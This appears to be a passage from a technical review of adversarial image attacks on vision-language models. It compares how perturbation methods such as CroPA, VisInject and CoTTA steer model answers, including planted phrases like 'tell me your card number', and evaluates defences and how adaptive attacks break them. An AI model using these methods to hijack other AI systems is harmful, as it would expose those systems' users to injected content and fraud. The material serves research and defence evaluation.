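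The two methods also leave different evidence. A hidden sentence telling the model what to say gives an auditor strong proof of intent, while faint noise in a product photo is easier to explain away. A seller who expects an inspection therefore has a reason to pay for the extra computing that the noise requires. A prankster who wants a delivery robot to stop has no such reason and can use a printed sign.

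## What happens when the assumptions are combined

A third party who plants an altered photograph may have to work without access to the victim's model, without knowing the question and within a tight limit on changes to each pixel value. Attackers have overcome each of these restrictions separately. Bailey and colleagues made LLaVA repeat a chosen sentence on 99% of new instructions with a pixel limit of 8/255, and Zhao and colleagues changed how closed models interpreted images in 60% to 97% of trials with a limit of 16/255. But they used different images for different goals, and neither rate measures how often one image could work on a closed model when the question is also unknown.

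Success rates measured separately for new questions and for other models usually can't be multiplied to predict how often one image will succeed at both. If one attack works on 90% of new questions and another on 60% of other models, the product, 54%, is the right estimate only if a single image achieves both rates and its failures on questions and on models are independent. In practice, each rate usually comes from an image whose whole perturbation was used for one purpose.

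### One perturbation, many demands

An attacker who wants an image to work across prompts and across models can put both into the sum:

minimise Σ_(m in S) Σ_(q in Q) Loss( M_m(x′, q), target(q) )

under the same limit ε on each pixel value.

S is the set of surrogate models and Q is the set of prompts. With four surrogates and ten prompts, the sum has 40 terms, but the attacker still has one set of pixels and one perturbation budget. In the earlier two-pixel example, adding a second prompt doubled the budget the attacker needed.

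The linear model used earlier to show how small changes add up also gives a rough estimate of how much larger the perturbation of a full-sized image must be to work across several prompts and models. Suppose each of k combinations of prompt and model has its own score, which weights each pixel value by +w or −w at random. With only one score to raise, the attacker gains ε·w·n from n pixel values. For k scores, the best compromise is to move each pixel value in the direction that raises most of them. Each score then gains only about √(2/(πk)) times as much. That is a quarter of the original gain for ten scores and an eighth for 40, so ε would have to be about four or eight times as large to make up the difference.

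Attacks can transfer because real prompts and models resemble one another, so successes across them aren't independent like coin tosses. Models fine-tuned from the same original are an extreme case, and the Visual Memory Injection images transferred between such models. But a larger perturbation budget doesn't guarantee transfer, since the jailbreak images of Schaeffer and colleagues failed on unrelated models even with no limit on pixel changes.

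### CroPA on new images and new models

Luo and colleagues also tested CroPA, their attack for many prompts, on new prompts and new images together, again with a budget of 16/255 and an exact-match rule. The success rate was near zero. This matters most to an attacker who wants one reusable pattern for any photograph, because someone planting a particular picture can compute a new perturbation for it.

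Success was also near zero on models with a very different architecture. The exception was a related pair, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which have similar vision encoders but different language models. Luo and colleagues describe the success rate between them as around 10%, but their detailed figures are lower. Images computed on BLIP-2 succeeded in 8% of trials on InstructBLIP, compared with 86% on BLIP-2 itself, and the rate in the other direction was 6%. Most of the successes came from classification and captioning prompts. On general questions, at most 1% of trials succeeded.

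Even a change of context can weaken the attack. OpenFlamingo accepts example images before the user's question, and adding two of them lowered CroPA's average success from 74% to 70%. When Mittal and colleagues repeated this test, average success fell from 77% to 66%, and success on captioning prompts fell from 42% to 3%.

Mittal and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that optimising a perturbation for one kind of transfer inevitably makes it worse at the others. They added a term to CroPA's loss that pulls some of the vision encoder's internal vectors towards those for a generated picture of the target. With "bomb" as the target, this raised exact-match success on BLIP-2 from 84% to 97% and their score for transfer to InstructBLIP from 51% to 69%. A fixed perturbation budget limits how well any image can do, but an attack that falls short of that limit can still improve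 on both measures.

### When any wrong answer counts

In their transfer tests, Mittal and colleagues counted any failure to give the correct answer as a successful attack, so the scores of 51% and 69% don't mean that InstructBLIP wrote the target text. When images made with ordinary CroPA on BLIP-2 were tested on InstructBLIP, the score was 51% by this measure, compared with 8% for exact matches in the original study. Each group made its own images, so the criterion may not explain the whole difference. The looser measure is also hard to interpret. It can't be a plain count of wrong answers, because some scores in the same set of tests are below 1%, and these models get far more than 1% of questions wrong without any attack.

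An attacker who only wants wrong answers can work under many restrictions at once. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) computed two reusable perturbations on one open model and added them to two of the pictures in a multi-image question. Their attacker doesn't know the pictures, the question or the victim's model. At a budget of 12/255, the attack succeeded in 75.8% of trials, averaged over five sets of questions and seven models, six of which were not used in the optimisation. The best earlier attacks averaged 56.3%.

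An attack counted as successful if the model gave any incorrect answer. A model guessing among four options would be wrong 75% of the time, so an attack that only stopped a model from using the pictures could succeed about that often on such questions. The result is good evidence that the perturbations disrupt unfamiliar models, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could choose what those models output.

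### VisInject: disturbed answers without the chosen content

*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) measured disturbance and delivery separately on the same answers. The attacker picks a short phrase, such as "visit www.example.com" or "tell me your card number", and wants it to appear in the model's answer when a user asks an ordinary question about a picture.

They built the altered pictures in two stages. First, they optimised an image to make a group of two, three or four open models produce the phrase, picking one of 60 questions at random for each of 2,000 steps. This image, u, didn't have to resemble any photograph. They then used AnyAttack, a ready-made network, to carry its signal into a real picture x:

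x′ = clip( x + clip( D(E(u)), −ε, ε ), 0, 1 )

E is a CLIP encoder that turns u into a vector, and D is a decoder that turns the vector into a noise pattern. The budget ε was 16/255.

Liu and Lao optimised one image for each combination of seven phrases and three groups of models, making 21 images. They added the noise from each one to seven pictures, which produced 147 altered pictures. They then asked 15 questions about each, using only the models in the group they had optimised the image for. This gave 6,615 pairs of answers, with one answer about the clean picture and one about the altered picture in each pair.

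The first measure, influence, is whether the answer changed. A simple program compares the text of the two answers and counts a disturbance if their similarity is below 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also judges whether the answer changed in substance. The second measure, precise injection, is whether the chosen content appeared in the answer. The same model checks for the phrase itself, something of the same kind (such as "account number" for "card number") or a fragment of the phrase's theme. Content that also appears in the answer to the clean picture doesn't count.

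The text comparison showed that 66.4% of the answers were disturbed, and the judge rated 46.6% as substantially or completely different. Only 50 answers (0.756%) had any trace of the chosen content: 31 had a fragment of the theme, 17 had something of the same kind, and two had the phrase verbatim or nearly so. In the published example of a near-verbatim case, a user asks Qwen2.5-VL to extract the text from a screenshot of code. The model instead describes a web browser and writes the address www.example.com, but omits the word "visit".

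Liu and Lao put the ratio of disturbance to delivery at about 90 to 1, using the program's figure for disturbance and the judge's figure for delivery. Using the judge's figures for both still gives a ratio of about 62 to 1.

The average of 66.4% combines very different results across models. The text comparison found a disturbance in at least 98.6% of cases on Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL, but in none on BLIP-2, which supplied a third of the pairs. Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2's design, which compresses each image into 32 vectors, may filter out the perturbation. But according to their appendix, BLIP-2 merely repeated the question for both clean and altered pictures, so the test can't show whether the attack would change its answers. CroPA controlled BLIP-2's answers in 86% of trials at the same budget.

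BLIP-2 also accounts for an apparent benefit from adding surrogates. Disturbance rose from 50.0% with two models to 66.2% with three and 74.7% with four, and Liu and Lao attribute this rise to the larger groups. But BLIP-2 was in every group, so its share of the answers fell from a half to a third and then a quarter. That would produce almost exactly the same rise if BLIP-2 were almost never disturbed and the other models almost always were.

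At least a trace of the chosen content appeared in about 0.77% of answers about the four screenshots and documents and 0.74% of answers about the three photographs, although Liu and Lao had expected delivery to be more common on screenshots and documents. The stronger cases in a smaller, hand-checked set did all come from screenshots or documents, where a web address or an account number would not seem out of place.

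The disturbance figures need a further check because Liu and Lao compare altered pictures with clean ones, not with pictures that carry random noise of the same size. Some of the changes in wording might come from noise in general rather than the attack. The text comparison is especially sensitive to rewording. It flagged every answer from Qwen2-VL, while the judge found a substantial change in only 56.2%.

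The judge may have missed some deliveries. In a sample of 110 pairs also labelled by Claude Opus 4.7, the judge missed two of the three cases with related content and two of the six with fragments, but it never reported a delivery where Claude found none. Even if the true total were three times the judge's count, the rate would be only about 2.3%.

### What VisInject says about white-box attacks

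Unfamiliar models or questions don't explain VisInject's low delivery rate, because Liu and Lao tested each picture on models they had used to optimise its signal, and took all 15 test questions from the 60 used in the optimisation. The most likely weak point is the second stage, where AnyAttack's decoder adds the signal to the photograph. The decoder was not trained to preserve a particular phrase, and this stage includes no check that the models still produce it. Liu and Lao also name the decoder as one cause of the gap.

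The result therefore doesn't show that direct white-box optimisation would fail at 16/255. At that budget, Attention Hijacking and the exact-string attack by Bailey and colleagues optimised an ordinary picture's pixels directly and got the exact text in answer to most new questions. A fair test of the decoder would optimise Liu and Lao's seven pictures directly, with the same models, phrases and questions, and give all the answers to the same judge.

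Liu and Lao tried one of their two most successful pictures on a closed model, GPT-4o. The model detected distortion, read the code correctly and didn't mention the address. They rightly treat this single trial as only suggestive.

### A possible counterexample

*Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports making closed models produce sentences the attacker chose, under all three restrictions. If so, this would be an exception to the pattern that attacks on perception transfer to closed models while attacks that dictate an answer don't.

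Their method, CoTTA, starts by placing the target sentence over the centre of the picture in faint letters. It then adjusts the letters' size and angle together with the other pixel changes to increase

cos( f(x′), f(picture of the sentence) ) + cos( f(x′), t(sentence) )

plus a similar term that compares the images patch by patch. Here f is a CLIP image encoder and t the matching text encoder. The picture of the sentence starts as white letters on a black background, and the method refines it during the attack.

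Ding and colleagues restricted both access and perturbation size in their experiments. They used three public CLIP encoders as surrogates and tested the images on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The letters and the other changes together stayed within 16/255. The objective doesn't contain the user's prompt, so the attacker doesn't need to know it. But the tests cover less than their definition of the attack, which requires success on every prompt. In one experiment they asked for a caption, and in the other they asked 100 questions, each with its own image. They didn't report how one image performs across many questions.

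The success measure is the main problem with the captioning result. The target was a short command such as "Search ICML website". Ding and colleagues describe their "hard" criterion as requiring the exact command, but they counted an answer as a success if a language model scored its similarity to the command above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, the attack succeeded in 74% of trials on GPT-4o, 53% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 2.5 and 7% on Claude 4.5.

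The average similarity on GPT-4o was only 0.339, which limits how many answers could have matched the sentence exactly. If 74% of the answers scored at least 0.3, they contributed at least 0.222 to the average, leaving at most 0.117. A perfect score of 1 adds 0.7 to the 0.3 already counted, so at most 0.117/0.7, or about 17%, of all trials could have scored 1. The same calculation gives at most 13% for GPT-5 and 15% for Gemini 2.5. Many of the other successes may be captions saying that the picture contains these words, rather than the model giving the command as its own advice.

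The question-answering result is much stronger. The target answer was "None of the above", and the attack succeeded in 82% of trials on GPT-4o, 58% on GPT-5, 79% on Gemini 2.5 and 2% on Claude 4.5. The average similarities were almost identical to the success rates (0.820 on GPT-4o, for example), which suggests that nearly every answer either matched the target fully or missed it completely. AttackVLM succeeded in at most 3% of trials, so the models rarely gave this answer by chance.

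CoTTA is therefore a partial counterexample. An attacker without the weights or the question got three closed models to give a chosen short answer at 16/255. But that answer fits almost any multiple-choice question, and the study doesn't show that the attacker can also make the models produce an arbitrary sentence or a correctly formed command. The method also relies on making the image resemble writing. When Ding and colleagues removed the faint letters, captioning success on GPT-4o fell from 74% to 54%. Without the part of the objective that matches the image to a picture of the sentence, it fell to 22%. The attack seems to work by making the model see words and then report or follow them, which fits the view that perception transfers best.

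### Which results can be compared

The table puts the main studies side by side. "Not used" means that the attacker computed the image without any question.

| Study | Access to the tested model | The user's question | Budget | Goal | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Weights | New instructions | 8/255 | One fixed sentence | Exact match | 99% |
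| Wang and colleagues, Attention Hijacking | Weights | Unrelated questions | 16/255 | Five fixed answers | Exact match | 65–96% |
| Luo and colleagues, BLIP-2 | Weights | Range of prompts | 16/255 | "unknown" | Exact match | 86% |
| Luo and colleagues, BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP | Weights of a related model | Range of prompts | 16/255 | "unknown" | Exact match | 8% |
| Liu and Lao | Weights, but noise from a ready-made decoder | Used in the optimisation | 16/255 | Seven phrases | Text changed / any trace / near-verbatim | 66.4% / 0.756% / 0.030% |
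| Zhang and colleagues, celebrities | Public encoders only | Not used | 8/255 | A different person | Model names that person | 22–54% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Public encoders only | Not used | 16/255 | Content of another picture | Judged match / every keyword | 60–97% / 16–48% |
| Ding and colleagues, captions | Public encoders only | Not used | 16/255 | A short command | Similarity above 0.3 | 7–81% |
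| Ding and colleagues, questions | Public encoders only | Not used | 16/255 | "None of the above" | Similarity above 0.3 | 2–82% |
| Ishmam and colleagues | Weights of one of seven models | Unknown | 12/255 | Any wrong answer | Incorrect answer | 75.8% |

The two rows for Luo and colleagues are the fairest comparison because only the tested model changes, while the method, budget, target and success rule stay the same. The fall from 86% to 8% is therefore good evidence of how much the success rate drops when the attacker loses access to the model. Comparing Bailey and colleagues' 99% with the 22% to 54% in the celebrity attack is much less informative, because those studies differ in access, goal and the kind of answer that counts as a success.

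Ishmam and colleagues' 75.8% is far higher than Luo and colleagues' 8%, despite a smaller budget, but it counts any wrong answer, while the 8% counts only exact matches, which are harder to achieve. Liu and Lao's results show how much the criterion matters. On the same images and answers, their attack succeeds two thirds of the time by one criterion and almost never by another.

Judged similarity has the same problem on a smaller scale, because researchers use different thresholds for success. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) counts a score of 0.3 as a success, and *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) requires more than 0.5. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* also reports results at 0.7. An answer that scores 0.4 would meet the first threshold but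 not the other two.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge's instructions. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) tells the judge not to penalise minor variations in detail. That is reasonable for testing whether a model reported a dog instead of a car, but if an attacker wants a user to visit a particular web address, a single wrong letter would be a failure.

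Even when attacks follow the same rules, the choice of images can affect the result. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) found that on all 12 models tested, the original and target images were slightly more alike in successful attacks than in failed ones. This doesn't prove that similarity caused the success, but it is a reason to compare attacks on the same image pairs.

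## Testing defences under a stated threat model

A defence has to withstand every altered image its threat model allows, because an attacker needs only one that works. Researchers cannot test them all, so a defence's measured robustness depends on the attacks they tried, as well as on the access, prompts and perturbation budget they gave the attacker.

### Processing the image before the model receives it

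Websites and apps often resize or compress a picture before it reaches a model. A defender can also do this deliberately, or add random noise. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) classifies such methods as training-free because they leave the model unchanged.

One way to halve an image's width and height is to average each two-by-two block of pixels. If an attack changes the four values in a block by +8, −8, +8 and −8 levels, the changes cancel out in the average, but if it raises all four by 8, the average also rises by 8.

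JPEG compression describes each small block of an image as a mixture of smooth and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more coarsely for fine detail. Suppose one pattern has a strength of 40, and compression rounds it to the nearest multiple of 20. If an attack raises the strength to 47, compression rounds it back to 40 and removes the change. But compression can also enlarge a change, since a strength raised to 52 is rounded to 60.

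Bailey and colleagues tested noise and JPEG compression on images that make LLaVA repeat a fixed sentence. Patches optimised at random positions survived heavy noise and strong compression better than small changes spread over the whole image. Whole-image changes with larger budgets were more robust to noise than those with smaller ones. They suspect that the patches work through the text and objects in them, which people can still make out through noise.

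They call the investigation preliminary and used only a small set of prompts. The noise also brightened the pictures, because the random amount added to each pixel value was never negative. More importantly, they had not optimised any of the images to survive processing. An attacker who expects resizing can include it in the optimisation, since averaging is differentiable. The tests therefore show how processing affects images from an attacker who didn't plan for it.

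### Training on attacked images

Developers can instead train a model to resist attacks. Adversarial training solves two nested problems:

min over θ of the average over training images of [ max over δ of Loss(x + δ; θ) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights. For each batch of images, an inner attack takes a few PGD steps to find perturbations within ε that raise the loss. An outer step then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The attack on the next batch uses the updated weights. The model may also become robust to perturbations larger than ε, but the objective only covers those within ε.

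In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues applied this idea to CLIP's vision encoder. Their method, FARE, minimises the following objective, as *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) sets out:

Σ max over δ of ‖ g_CLIP(x) − g(x + δ) ‖², with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The original encoder, g_CLIP, stays fixed while g is trained to give an attacked image nearly the same vector that g_CLIP gives the clean one. Developers can then put g into an existing vision-language model without retraining the rest. The formula contains no user prompt, so the training doesn't depend on any particular question. An earlier method, TeCoA, made CLIP more robust as a classifier but worsened the performance of vision-language models that used the resulting encoder.

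Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that an encoder's robustness is limited when its vectors are kept close to CLIP's. They built LLaVA around an encoder adversarially trained on web-scale image and text data, and trained the connector and language model to work with it. In a second version, they also attacked the images, with a budget of 4/255, while training LLaVA to follow instructions.

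The table shows average accuracy on four sets of questions about images. The attacker had white-box access, knew the question and only wanted a wrong answer. The FARE encoder was also trained at 4/255.

| Vision encoder in LLaVA | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 54.6% | 14.0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 48.5% | 30.9% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Web-scale adversarial training | 51.9% | 43.0% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
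| The same encoder, with attacks during instruction training | 49.4% | 43.0% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

The ordinary attack took 100 steps and used one correct answer to compute the loss. The stronger one used several correct answers, then attacked the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. Doubling the perturbation budget to 8/255 lowered FARE's accuracy by five percentage points, and switching to the stronger attack at that budget lowered it by nearly 12 more. FARE would have seemed almost twice as accurate at 8/255 if only the ordinary attack had been used.

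Even the best model lost about two fifths of its accuracy under the stronger attack. The robust encoders also lowered LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in clean pictures, from 42.9% with standard CLIP to 36.3% for the model in the last row and 31.0% with FARE.

Adding attacks to the instruction training helped only when the encoder was already robust. With standard CLIP, it lowered clean accuracy to 36.5%, and the stronger attack still reduced accuracy to zero. A robust encoder also gave little protection when Malik and colleagues paired it with a standard one. At a perturbation bound of 4/255, one robust encoder's captioning score fell from 93 to 18 when they added standard CLIP.

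The choice of model used to compute the attack can change the result even more. Images computed at 8/255 on LLaVA with standard CLIP lowered the FARE version's captioning score only from 118 to 114, while images computed on the FARE version itself lowered it to 19. The first test shows only that attacks on standard CLIP transfer poorly to FARE. It would mislead a developer who plans to publish the weights, because attackers could then compute images on the FARE version directly.

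Other recent methods have made smaller gains or been tested under easier conditions. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that its encoder improved LLaVA's average question-answering accuracy by 1.4% over FARE at 8/255. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) tested CLIP as a classifier at 1/255, where average accuracy fell from 56.1% on clean images to 33.6% under the stronger of two attacks. This is evidence about changes of one intensity level per pixel, but not about the larger budgets common in attacks on vision-language models.

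### What a certificate covers

A better attack could lower any of these accuracy figures. A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation of a stated size can change the result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed a widely used method of this kind in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The method adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds still largely overlap, which limits how much the vote can change. If the winning label has a probability of at least p under the noise, with p above one half, no perturbation with an l2 length below

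R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is therefore about 1.16. Because p has to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

The guarantee applies even if the attacker has the weights and knows about the smoothing. But it limits the l2 norm, and for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, perturbations within 8/255 can be up to 12.2 long, more than ten times R. To cover every perturbation within an l-infinity budget ε, the certificate needs

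ε · √n ≤ R

where n is the number of pixel values. A radius of 1.16 covers a budget of only about 0.003, or three quarters of one level.

Most of the perturbations allowed at 8/255 lie outside the certified ball, not just those at the extreme corners. If each value changes by a random amount between −8/255 and +8/255, the perturbation typically has a length of about 7. Certifying a radius of 12.2 with p = 0.99 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 5.2, more than five times the full pixel range, which would make any picture unrecognisable. A perturbation outside the certified ball may still be harmless, but the proof doesn't rule out an attack.

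Vision-language models are harder to certify because they write text instead of choosing a label. A tester can turn the answer into a label by checking, for example, whether it contains a particular web address. The certificate then covers that property of the answer for one image and one prompt, so a different prompt needs its own certificate.

### A detector, and an attacker who knows about it

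A detector tries to flag altered images instead of making the model resist them. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a CLIP-style model to compare each image with 70 general text prompts about subjects such as animals, vehicles and food. The method summarises the similarities in 43 numbers, some of which measure how much the results change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network, trained on clean and attacked images, turns these numbers into a score.

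The threat model gives the attacker the CLIP-style model's weights and gradients and the class descriptions it uses to label images, but doesn't specify whether the attacker knows about the detector. In the main tests, the attacker tries to cause a wrong label but doesn't try to avoid detection. A separate comparison with other detectors uses attacks that take the detector into account.

The table gives results as ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random attacked image higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%. It covers one type of vision encoder and two datasets of small images. The CW attack keeps the total squared change small, and the Flow attack moves pixels instead of changing their colours.

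| Attack | CIFAR-10, main test | CIFAR-10, detector-aware | STL-10, main test | STL-10, detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.9% | 82.4% | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| CW | 99.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 81.4% |
| Flow | 99.9% | 76.9% | 99.5% | 84.1% |

For PGD on CIFAR-10, the detector ranked about 1% of pairs wrongly in the main test and 18% in the detector-aware test. The two tests followed different protocols, so the attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole difference. Vashagh and Razavi-Far conclude that the detector remains useful against attackers who know about it, and it beat four other detectors in the comparison. But they don't describe the detector-aware attack in enough detail for readers to judge its strength.

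A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still raise many false alarms. In a PGD test on CIFAR-10 without detector-aware attacks, the detector caught 92.9% of attacked images at a setting that flagged 5% of clean ones. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, the detector would raise about 54 false alarms for every attack it caught.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's 2018 work on obfuscated gradients showed why defence tests need one. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero and PGD never moves the image. The defence would appear perfect, even if a slightly larger change could cross into the next level and fool the model.

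To test such a defence properly, researchers can keep the rounding when they run the model but ignore it when they compute the gradient. If the defence is random, they can average the loss over many random draws:

minimise E_t [ Loss( M(t(x′), q), target ) ]

where t is the random processing, such as added noise, and E_t is the average over its possible outcomes. This is the same idea as optimising an image over many prompts.

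Some results suggest that the test has failed. With no limit on pixel changes, an attacker can replace the whole picture, so a defence that still seems robust was probably tested with a broken attack. The test is also suspect if an attack built on a surrogate model succeeds more often than a white-box attack on the defended model.

In many recent tests, researchers still compute the attack without accounting for the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) reports that the standard way to test defences applied to CLIP at inference is to compute the attack on undefended CLIP, then apply the defence to the attacked images. Researchers call this white-box because the attacker has CLIP's weights, although the attacker doesn't know about the defence. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) proposes a defence of this type and acknowledges that adaptive attacks can circumvent such methods.

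*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) shows how misleading these tests can be. Its defence flips and rotates an image, measures how CLIP's vector changes and uses the direction of change to correct the vector. The defended model's average accuracy on 13 datasets was 80.9% under an ordinary PGD attack at 4/255, but only about 60% on clean images. On one dataset of photographs from 211 countries, it scored 65.6% on attacked images and 16.5% on clean ones.

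Removing the attack can't alone explain why CLIP did better on attacked images than on clean ones. Su and Balogh found that their defence, ATAC, exploits a flaw in untargeted gradient attacks. The likely reason is that these attacks use the correct label to compute the perturbation, which therefore contains information about that label. ATAC can then recover an answer that CLIP wouldn't have found in the clean image. Adaptive attacks removed most of ATAC's robustness, although Su and Balogh report that it still did better than other defences of its type.

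Malik and colleagues tested random noise more thoroughly, on LLaVA with the standard CLIP encoder. Their attacker had the model's weights, knew the range of the noise and averaged the loss over several noisy copies. Noise still raised performance from near zero to about the level of the robust models. It also raised the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the attacked images and those of the clean originals from 0.53 to 0.71.

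They caution that this protection doesn't extend to fully adaptive white-box attackers, and describe noise as a "black-box defense". The label is confusing because their attacker had the model's weights but lacked full knowledge of the processing.

Tests of these defences also provide little evidence about unknown user prompts. *PDA* (2026) reports that researchers mostly evaluate the defences on classification with CLIP, which involves no user question.

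In the Laundering study, Zhang and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks quickly break most defences and that the rest cover only a narrow set of attacks. Even if each image had only a 5% chance of getting past a defence, independently of the others, an attacker who privately tested 50 images would have about a 92% chance of finding one that works. Zhang and colleagues see more promise in changing the system around the model, for example by checking cryptographic evidence that a particular camera took the picture.

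### What a defence paper should state

For access:

- Which weights and gradients the attacker has, listed separately for the vision encoder, the language model and any detector or processing step.
- Whether the attacker knows how the defence works, and how the researchers adapted their attacks to it.
- How many optimisation steps and attempts the attacker gets, and whether the attacker can test images on the defended system first.

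For the user's prompt:

- Whether the attacker knows the exact prompt, only its topic or neither.
- Which prompts the researchers used to compute the attack and which they held out. Results for captioning alone don't establish robustness for other questions.
- Whether the attacker wants any wrong answer or a particular one, and what counts as success.

For the perturbation:

- The norm, the budget and the image resolution, and whether the limit applies before or after resizing.
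- Accuracy on clean images, at the budget used in training and at larger budgets.
- For a certified defence, the radius, the confidence level and the largest l-infinity budget that the radius fully covers.
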